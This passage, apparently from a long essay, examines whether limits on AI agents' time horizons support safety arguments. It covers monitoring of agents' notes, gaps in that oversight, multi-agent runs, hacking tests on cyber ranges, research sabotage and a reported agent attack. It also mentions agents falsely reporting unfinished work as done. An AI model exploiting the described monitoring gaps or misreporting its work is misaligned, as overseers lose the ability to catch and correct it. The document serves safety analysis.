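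In 1879 the society signed a contract with Oxford University Press, and the project acquired the supports it had lacked. Each of them dealt with a different kind of failure:

- **Forgetting.** Nobody could remember millions of quotations. Volunteers wrote each one on its own slip in a standard layout, and Murray's staff sorted the slips into more than a thousand pigeonholes. An assistant could then work on a word without having met the person who found the quotations.
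- **Too much work for one editor.** From 1888 Henry Bradley edited separate parts of the alphabet with a separate staff, and two more editors later did the same. A delay in one letter did not stop work on another.
- **Endless improvement.** Murray could always find another quotation. The publisher demanded faster progress and tried to limit the length, and it published the dictionary in parts. Once a part was in print, the editors could not keep rewriting it.
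- **Unnoticed mistakes.** Outside scholars read the proofs. One of them, Fitzedward Hall, did so for about twenty years.
- **Death.** Murray died in 1915 and Bradley in 1923. The remaining editors, William Craigie and Charles Onions, had the slips, the published volumes and a settled method, and they finished the work.

These supports did not always work. The slips for "bondmaid" went missing, and the word did not appear until a supplement in 1933. A single case also can't show how much each support contributed. Murray was unusually able and hard-working, and the publisher paid for decades of losses. But the work continued after Murray died in 1915, although it had nearly ended when Coleridge died in 1861.

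### How often large projects go wrong

The dictionary's publisher expected four volumes in ten years. After five years, the editors had reached the word "ant". They finished the first edition, which filled ten volumes, 49 years after the contract.

This is extreme, but large projects usually miss their targets. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies them, has collected results for more than 16,000, from dams and railways to computer systems. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% met both and also delivered the promised benefits. The organisations that missed their targets had managers, written plans, contracts and reviews.

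Long projects miss their targets partly because of how the targets are set. Flyvbjerg blames over-optimism, and also supporters who deliberately underestimate costs to get a project approved. A railway with good engineers may open three years late because its timetable was dishonest. The figures are therefore better evidence that people predict long projects badly than that they lose track of them. Railways and dictionaries that are finished late still serve their purpose.

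A project can survive many errors if its supporters can keep paying for it. Most of these projects had owners who could ask for more money, explain the delay and carry on. A project with a fixed budget or limited time would have survived fewer errors.

### What follows for the argument from long tasks

The dictionary's editors completed it even though none of them sustained the whole chain of dependent steps it required. This contradicts an assumption behind the argument from long tasks, that someone who cannot sustain a long chain of dependent steps cannot bring about anything that needs one. No one person has to stay coherent throughout a long project if records, rules and other people make up for what each person forgets or leaves unfinished. A test of one AI agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about what it could do as part of a larger arrangement, such as a team of agents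 with shared memory files.

But most of the supports that helped the dictionary depend on cooperation, openness and shared aims, and anyone secretly planning harm would lack much of this. An investigator could reconstruct the work from the same written records that let a successor continue it. Reviewers would have to see the plan, and any new recruit might report it. A lone plotter can still use habits, private plans and personal rules, but Heath and Anderson consider these inner resources meagre compared with what surroundings and other people provide.

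Secrecy does not rule out the stronger supports entirely. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most of them did not know what they were helping to make. They could contribute without knowing or sharing the aim because the project divided the work into nearly independent parts. However, the project had a government's money and legal powers, and Soviet spies still got in. Plotters hiding from their own organisation would not have that backing, though they too might get help from people who thought they were doing ordinary work.

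## Whether notes, checks and teams give AI agents the same reach

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and by default it remembers nothing from earlier sessions. An AI agent starting a new session is like an editor who takes over a dictionary after a predecessor's death and inherits the notes and the method. Developers therefore build scaffolds that give agents some of the help people get from records, reviewers and departments.

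### How a scaffold carries work past one session

Suppose an agent has to build a booking system for a hotel, and the job would fill its context window many times over. The simplest support is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary when the window is nearly full. This lets the agent continue, but the model has to choose what to leave out before it knows what later steps will need. If the summary omits that the hotel closes its top floor in winter, the agent may build a system that accepts January bookings for those rooms.

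Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a way to make such losses recoverable. The system keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the agent can look up any part of it. If the program that runs the agent crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

Compaction leaves another problem, which Anthropic describes in its guidance on building applications with long-running agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it estimated to be the limit of its window, and shortening the record did not stop this. Anthropic instead ended the session and started a fresh instance with an empty window and a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The fresh instance does not rush to finish, but it has only the information that the previous instance wrote down.

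Version control, software that records every change to a set of files, lets an agent undo a bad change and lets several agents work on separate copies and then merge them. Automated tests can reveal when an agent has declared a half-finished job done or broken something that used to work, but only if somebody thought to test for that fault. For the hotel, a test might try to book the same room twice and check that the system refuses.

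Some qualities, such as whether the booking page is pleasant to use, have no simple test. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, so it had a separate agent judge it. Making that evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work.

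Finally, a planner can divide the job among other agents, so that none of them has to keep track of the whole project. But a mistake in the plan spreads to everything built on it, so Anthropic told its planner to describe what the product should do and leave the technical details to the agent that built it.

None of these supports reveals whether the project has the right aim. Suppose the first session misreads the request and records that the hotel wants to sell every room twice. Later instances will treat this note as their instructions, write tests to match it and carefully build what it describes. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the software company Cursor, reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents "will follow instructions to the end, good or bad".

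Notes can therefore keep an agent's goal consistent when the model alone would not. Each instance adopts the same aim from the same file, even if none of them would have chosen it. This aim is easier to correct than one acquired in training, because a person can edit the file.

### Long projects by teams of agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with no agent in charge, wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed the file. A new instance then started and used the project's progress notes to learn where the work stood. The finished compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Willison (2026)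 reports that Chris Lattner, known for his own work on compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. When the agents tried to compile Linux, the hardest part of the job, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini, not the agents, found a way to divide the work so that they could look for different bugs in different files. He wrote a test that built most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler.

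The agents also reached a limit that more sessions did not remove. Towards the end, fixes and new features frequently broke something else. The agents' compiler produced a version of one component, needed to start Linux on some processors, that was over 60 kilobytes when the limit was 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that component instead.

Cursor's agents had a larger task, to build a web browser from scratch, and its engineers tried several ways of organising them. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the earliest team design, in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Agents held claims for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. A later design put one agent in overall control, but it had too many duties. It stopped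 work at random and reported that it had finished when it had not.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner a written report of its findings and concerns. According to Lin, the system ran for a week without anyone intervening.

Errors do not have to accumulate over a long project if the agents can find and repair them. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, a single typing mistake could stop the whole team of agents. When it tolerated some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed small and steady. In a later run, a major reorganisation left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days.

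But Fortune (2026) reported that the browser remained buggy and incomplete. Its first version had a basic structure that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames this on the original instructions, which the agents had followed.

The best-documented project of 2026 is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

for any *n* greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995. The task was to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts by Claude agents failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so that any agent can see which pieces are ready for work. Anthropic says that this shared map was particularly helpful against memory problems. In its technical report, Anthropic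 says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Reaching that size took some engineering, because on a single shared machine Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs when resources ran out. The large team had an easier start than the first one, since it received a list of milestones and some finished pieces from the earlier proof. During the run, the scaffold sent the lead agent 19 reminders of how much time remained.

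The table compares the four runs. A token is the fragment of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes at one time.

| Run | Agents | Duration | Output | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 16 | Two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | 100,000 lines, for just under $20,000 | Tests, and a way to divide the hardest task |
| Browser | Several hundred at a time | About a week | Over 1 million lines | The team's structure, and instructions revised between runs |
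| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines, about 6 billion tokens | The goal, and occasional comments |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One-seventh of the lines, one-third of the tokens | 60 statements to prove, definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved results |

The number of lines of code is a poor measure of achievement. OpenAI describes a project of about a million lines that took five months, with three engineers directing its coding agents throughout. Cursor's agents wrote about as much in a week without direction, but the result was a browser not intended for use.

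These runs are strong evidence against premise 2 if it means that no AI system can complete a long chain of dependent steps. But the conditions were favourable. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, and the agents that wrote the compiler could compare their work with GCC's. Retries were so effective in the earlier calculation because the checks were this reliable. The agents could also fail repeatedly without having to hide it. A plan to earn money or deceive a security team would have neither advantage, and the three leading models that recently tried to run real businesses all lost money.

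### Limits that belong to the scaffold

If a team succeeds where a single agent fails, the single agent failed partly because of its tools. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 by asking it to make a program for designing simple video games. Working alone, the model produced an attractive program whose central feature did not work, because the characters on the screen did not respond to the player. With a planner and an evaluator, the model produced a playable game from the same one-sentence request, though this version cost more than twenty times as much.

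Opus 4.6 is a clearer case, because its scaffold determined whether it passed the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had set as a threshold. The model reached at most about 213-fold in the standard setup but 427-fold with a new scaffold. Anyone who based a safety argument on the standard score would have mistaken a limit of the tools for a limit of the model.

This was a single test on speeding up code, where an agent can time every attempt and learn immediately whether it helped. A scaffold may help less on tasks without such feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. They consider measuring how much each contributes to be an open problem.

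The division also changes as models improve. Opus 4.5 did not rush to finish as Sonnet 4.5 had, so Anthropic stopped restarting its sessions. Opus 4.6 no longer needed to be given one feature at a time. In a run that lasted about four hours and cost $124, it spent over two hours building a music program without that help. The evaluator still found that the recording button did not record anything. A developer who wants to know the limits of a new model has to test it with new scaffolds too, since the old ones compensate for weaknesses it may no longer have.

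### Plans that overseers can read

Defenders of the argument from long tasks can reasonably reply that task lists, handoff files and progress notes extend an agent's reach because they are written down, which also means overseers can read them. An agent that relies on such notes to carry out a harmful plan leaves evidence of the plan.

Anthropic developed this reply in its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6. A fresh instance could get a complex hidden plan by working it out again or by receiving it from another instance. Anthropic thought the model reasoned too poorly without visible text to work out such a plan often and consistently. An instance passing the plan to another would have to use channels such as shared code or internal messages, where staff and automatic monitors can see the plain text. The same applies within one long session, because the summary that replaces older material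 is also text.

Anthropic added that the first attempt to spread a plan might fail or cause odd behaviour that people would notice, and that if the plan did reach hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so Anthropic expected to have time to stop the spread.

This argument explains why a scaffold helps an honest project more than a secret one, but it applies only to complex plans. If every instance already has the same simple aim, the instances do not need to communicate it to each other.

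The argument also depends on somebody reading the text. At the time of the report, an automatic supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for over 90% of Anthropic's employees. Each check covered the session's earlier actions as well. If the supervisor chose actions at random, a session with 20 of them would have about an 88% chance of at least one check:

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

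But the supervisor raised roughly 10,000 alerts a week, and other models had to filter them. Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end. For customers outside the company, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage, only ordinary channels for reporting problems. Staff had also become less careful when reviewing commands because they rarely saw malicious ones, and most let Claude make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

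Anthropic watched its agents much more closely in the second Fermat run. Martin explains that each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access, an automatic filter checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed every action. People could not have done this review themselves. One person reading full time would need about 150 years to read the 6 billion tokens of the first proof, if they were ordinary English. People could still check the plans and notes, which were far shorter than the work, but they would have to rely on AI monitors to find out whether the work matched the plan.

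Anthropic's point about timing is weaker when agents work fast. Anthropic's agents needed 11 days for the first proof but little more than one day for the second. Coordination between instances can also go undiscovered for some time, as in July, when an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents lasted several days. Better models may also leave fewer written records to check. Anthropic dropped the handoff files and the division into stages because newer models could do without them. It did this to save time and money and did not intend to make the work harder to oversee.

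### How much a model can work out without writing

Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not work out a complex plan from scratch in each session depends on how much a model can think without writing anything down. Researchers can also measure this ability as a 50% time horizon, by making the model answer without written reasoning.

Anthropic estimated this horizon for Opus 4.6 at 2.4 minutes on mathematics problems, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem. It had to choose the test carefully because the model did well without written reasoning on a well-known mathematics competition, where most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic traced that success to answers that had leaked into the training data.

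A broader set of tests called Think Fast covers mathematics, puzzles, programming, spotting sabotage and other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes on these tests, though the data were compatible with anything from under one minute to about an hour. In September 2026, researchers estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They described this as a marked acceleration since the Think Fast results came out.

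The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests were too easy for it. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes.

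The assumption of complete failure is hard to defend for the shortest of these imaginary problems, which take people two to four hours. Astra did well on many of the longer problems in the real tests, so it might solve a fair share of these too, and the true figure would then be higher. Astra's horizon also differed greatly between tasks, which a single figure does not show. It was about 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle that requires many deductions that depend on one another, about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, which offers the closest comparison with Opus 4.6, and over two hours on judging from a list of actions whether an agent was committing sabotage.

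Requiring higher reliability lowers these numbers, as it does for ordinary horizons. With the imaginary tests included, the problems Astra solves four times in five are only about a minute and a half long. This matters because Anthropic's argument was about working out a plan "frequently and consistently". Separate instances would each have to reach compatible plans without communicating, and a model that gets twenty-minute problems right half the time would often reach different ones.

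These tests measure what a model can work out for one answer, but an agent on a long task produces thousands of outputs, so they don't measure planning over a long job. Still, Anthropic made its argument about a model with a horizon of around three minutes, and the estimate for Astra is several times that. In ten or twenty minutes, a person can weigh up a situation and choose a next move, but could not design a research programme or a month-long operation. A model would still have to write a good deal down for these larger plans. The case for relying on its notes is weaker for simple plans, and developers would have to measure the horizon again for each new model before using the argument.

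## Whether measured time horizons describe real and harmful work

Measuring each new model's time horizon helps a safety argument only if the test tasks resemble the harmful tasks. A time horizon is an average over software tasks that a program can mark automatically. Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm requires an upper limit on how well it could do at a particular harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network or secretly sabotaging its research. A model may be less capable than its horizon implies at real work, which is messier than a test, but more capable at some harmful tasks that suit AI agents unusually well.

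### Work that a program cannot mark

Companies train agents with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. Code can be scored by running its tests, and a mathematical answer by checking whether it is correct, but a choice of research direction can't be scored this way because it may take months to find out whether it was good.

METR's November 2026 tests included work that depends on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. The models did less well on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would find people's designs useful. The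 models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They used the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answers. To make these answers clear, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only strongly held judgements. They estimate that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

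A model that tried to sabotage a few important experiments but could not tell strong proposals from weak ones would waste many of its attempts on experiments that hardly mattered. METR (2026) saw a related weakness in judgement when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly how to measure success and which information to prioritise.

Breaking into a computer system requires less judgement of this kind. The target may be obvious, and the agent usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked. The judgement results are therefore better evidence that AI cannot skilfully sabotage research than that it cannot hack.

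### What happens when staff delegate their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

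Agents also needed help with many of the longer tasks they completed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. The hours are the agents' time, so some of these tasks might have taken a person days. Still, an agent with a harmful plan could not openly ask for such help.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its ordinary business. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

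#### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He found that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. His numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

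Naam replies to three objections, each of which affects how much the comparison can show. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure. He reconstructed the time horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements. One reconstruction gives the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. But in November METR reported that the longest *50%* horizon of any public model was about 27 hours. An 80% horizon is often about a fifth as long, which would be 5.4 hours for that model. If its success rate falls as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did, its 80% horizon would be only 2.7 hours. So this reconstruction is probably much too high, but the estimates based on METR's measurement are still 13 to 27 times OpenAI's figure.

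Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic's models were much better at real work, OpenAI's figures would understate what the best models can do. Epoch's test is some evidence against this, since Fable 5.2 did not meet the employee standard either.

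The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. People at work sometimes hand over a job that nobody could finish because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. Such tasks greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

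The table shows roughly how large this effect is. The lower rows use a logistic curve that passes through an 80% success rate at 12 minutes and 46% at just under three hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. This assumes that OpenAI's hours are human hours and that both success rates describe similar models.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, best public model | 27 hours | 2.7 to 5.4 hours (estimated) |
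| OpenAI's delegated tasks | About 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| The same, if 15% are impossible | About 3.3 hours | About 49 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but less of it at 50%, where METR's figure would still be about eight times OpenAI's. Naam is still right about the main point, that agents are much less reliable at delegated research than their benchmark horizons suggest.

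This helps the argument from long tasks if harmful plans resemble everyday research. Running a secret business or steering a laboratory's decisions probably would, because both involve unclear aims and other people. But work that falls short of an employer's standard could still be good enough to cause harm. For example, a saboteur's code only has to do the damage once, so it doesn't have to be code that a company's staff could understand and maintain.

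### One horizon for very different skills

OpenAI's two success rates illustrate how a single time horizon can hide large differences between kinds of task, even within AI research. Suppose that the training-run checks and the inference coding tasks would take a person equally long, though they may not. On a success curve with the slope of Opus 4.6, an agent that completes 79% of one kind and 25% of the other has a horizon 57 times as long for the first. With a steeper slope of 1, it is still 11 times as long.

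Time horizons vary even more in tests of what models can work out without writing. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was almost 500 times as long for recognising sabotage as for one kind of number puzzle. A safety argument that used the average would greatly overestimate the model's horizon for the puzzles and greatly underestimate its horizon for recognising sabotage.

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to an earlier METR study in which human time had little correlation with AI success at understanding videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in such cases, because an agent may fail a task that takes a person two minutes and complete one that takes two days.

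METR's software tasks cannot show that human time predicts how difficult a particular kind of attack is for a model. An estimate that an attack would take a human expert 200 hours is therefore not enough to conclude that a model with a 20-hour horizon could not carry it out.

### A direct test of harmful ability

AISI, the British government's testing institute, measures hacking ability directly, using simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

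The hardest test network is called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers planned it against likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

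Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that the result depends on. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

These conditions affect a safety argument in different ways. Testing without safeguards is right for an argument that models are unable to cause harm, but would be wrong for an argument that safeguards would stop them. Testing without defenders is realistic for a neglected network, but not for a company whose staff would notice an intruder and respond. The extra access is a flaw in the test, because these runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without it.

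Within those limits, the models were very reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. An attacker who can repeat a $50 attempt many times would not need a success rate this high.

AISI told the models to attack, so the test measures their ability and not their goals. Many routes to catastrophe would include a break-in, though a break-in alone is not a catastrophe. A developer can no longer say that current models are unable to break in, only that they have not shown they can do it against an active defence.

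The difference between the models also shows that averages can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. Average success over many tasks tends to rise gradually from one model to the next, but on Zero Energy, success went from none of the runs to all of them.

### How exact the hours are

Even as a description of software work, a time horizon is quite uncertain for the best models. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons. METR's task suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a person would need. The model was also close to the upper limit of what the suite could measure, so it failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended.

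METR had already tried to fix the shortage in January 2026 by more than doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more. That narrowed the estimates for the models of the time, but within a few months newer models had again reached the top of the suite's range. Readings above about 16 hours on that suite are unreliable, so the 17 hours that Metavert lists for an early version of Mythos Preview is best read as "at least as long as the suite can measure". METR intended its newer, harder tasks to solve this problem.

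The estimates of how long tasks take humans add further uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid measurement. Most of the other times are based on about four attempts each. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals in the final results by 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time would hardly change, because the error would affect every model equally.

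ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. If so, they would have finished sooner than an average professional, making the long tasks look shorter and the best models less capable than they are. A safety argument based on these measurements would then underestimate the danger.

The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian is more reassuring about the shape of the curve. The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes mainly changes the estimates for older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, their curves and METR's nearly coincide. But a safety argument about month-long plans depends on how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours, where the data end, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it keeps rising in the same way.

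They also found that METR's time horizons may measure something slightly different from the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that scores each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty with a single number. After they rescaled the ability scores, these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizons did. METR's chart is therefore a good ranking of the models' general ability at software, but the hours it assigns to them, which a safety argument relies on, are less certain.

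Nguyen and Fithian start by assuming that the tasks are representative of real ones. Statistical corrections cannot show whether a set of software problems is representative of the work involved in theft, sabotage or fraud.

### Why an average cannot serve as a limit

Suppose that a model's chances of success at *n* different tasks are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>. Their average can never be greater than the largest of them:

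$$\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n}\leq \max(p_1,p_2,\dots,p_n)$$

If a model averages 60% on a group of tasks, it completes at least one of them 60% of the time or more. A high average can therefore refute a claim that the model is unable to do such tasks. The claim does not follow from a low average, because the model may fail most of the tasks and still be excellent at one.

Opus 4.6 had this sort of uneven record. METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model completed 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. If one of those four had been a harmful task, the model's 12-hour average would have been little help in judging the danger.

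The problem gets worse when several routes lead to the same harm. Suppose that a model completes 20% of tasks of a certain length, because it can always do one in five and can never do the others. If any of ten unrelated tasks would cause the harm, the chance that the model can do at least one is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

The model would still have to find the right task, and its failures on the others might expose it. A plan that has to stay hidden would therefore succeed less often than this. But the 20% figure describes a typical task, and a model pursuing a goal would look for the easiest one.

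The 50% horizon is useful for comparing models, and the 80% horizon for judging what they can do dependably, but neither shows what a model *cannot* do. To show that, a developer needs to know how long tasks must be before success becomes very rare. By the same formula as before, Opus 4.6 would fall to a 1% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. That estimate is not credible because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and METR's tasks cannot be used to produce a better one.

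METR ran into this difficulty with Mythos 5 in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit quickly, but the model did too well on them to establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, as well as the weaknesses it had seen. The estimate was reasonable, but METR said that a more confident one would need more time, tests and information.

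A safety argument should instead use an upper estimate of the model's success rate at the hardest unavoidable step in each harmful route. For a break-in, a test like AISI's might measure this. For research sabotage, the step might be picking out an experiment that matters and altering it unnoticed. The developer should test the model without safeguards and with the best available scaffold, and should have some reason to believe the model is really trying.

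Even a perfect record of failure leaves some doubt. If a model fails *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and thirty failures in thirty attempts with one as high as 9.5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The attempts would also have to use varied versions of the step, since repeated failures at the same version add little information. This is a lot of testing for one step of one route, which explains some of the appeal of a single time horizon that seems to cover every long plan.

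## How quickly the argument expires as time horizons double

If a model fails at a step three hundred times, that limits how often that model is likely to succeed, but a stronger successor may come out before the testers finish. A developer who argues that its models are safe because they lack an ability therefore needs to estimate how long they will lack it. Time horizons are more useful for this estimate than for judging a single model, because their growth rate is easier to measure than their length at any one time.

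### The measured record

In March 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of the best public model at about an hour and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They have grown faster since then.

| First measured | Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
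| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first three rows give METR's January 2026 re-estimates of older models on its enlarged task suite. GPT-5's estimate changed most, from an initial 2 hours 17 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction. The suite could not measure how far Mythos Preview's horizon exceeded 16 hours, because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert.

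In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months means 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts and which tasks are in the suite. In January METR estimated 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. With the old suite, its estimate for models released since 2023 had been 165 days.

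Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of allowing for them, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. METR also notes that a consistent error in estimating the length of its longest tasks could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

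Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may also have been easy to achieve. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.6 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AIs as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore double three or four times in that range with only a modest gain in ability. This doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models already had time horizons above 30 minutes by then.

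### How many months are left

If the horizon of the best models keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some threshold is

$$\text{months left}=D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

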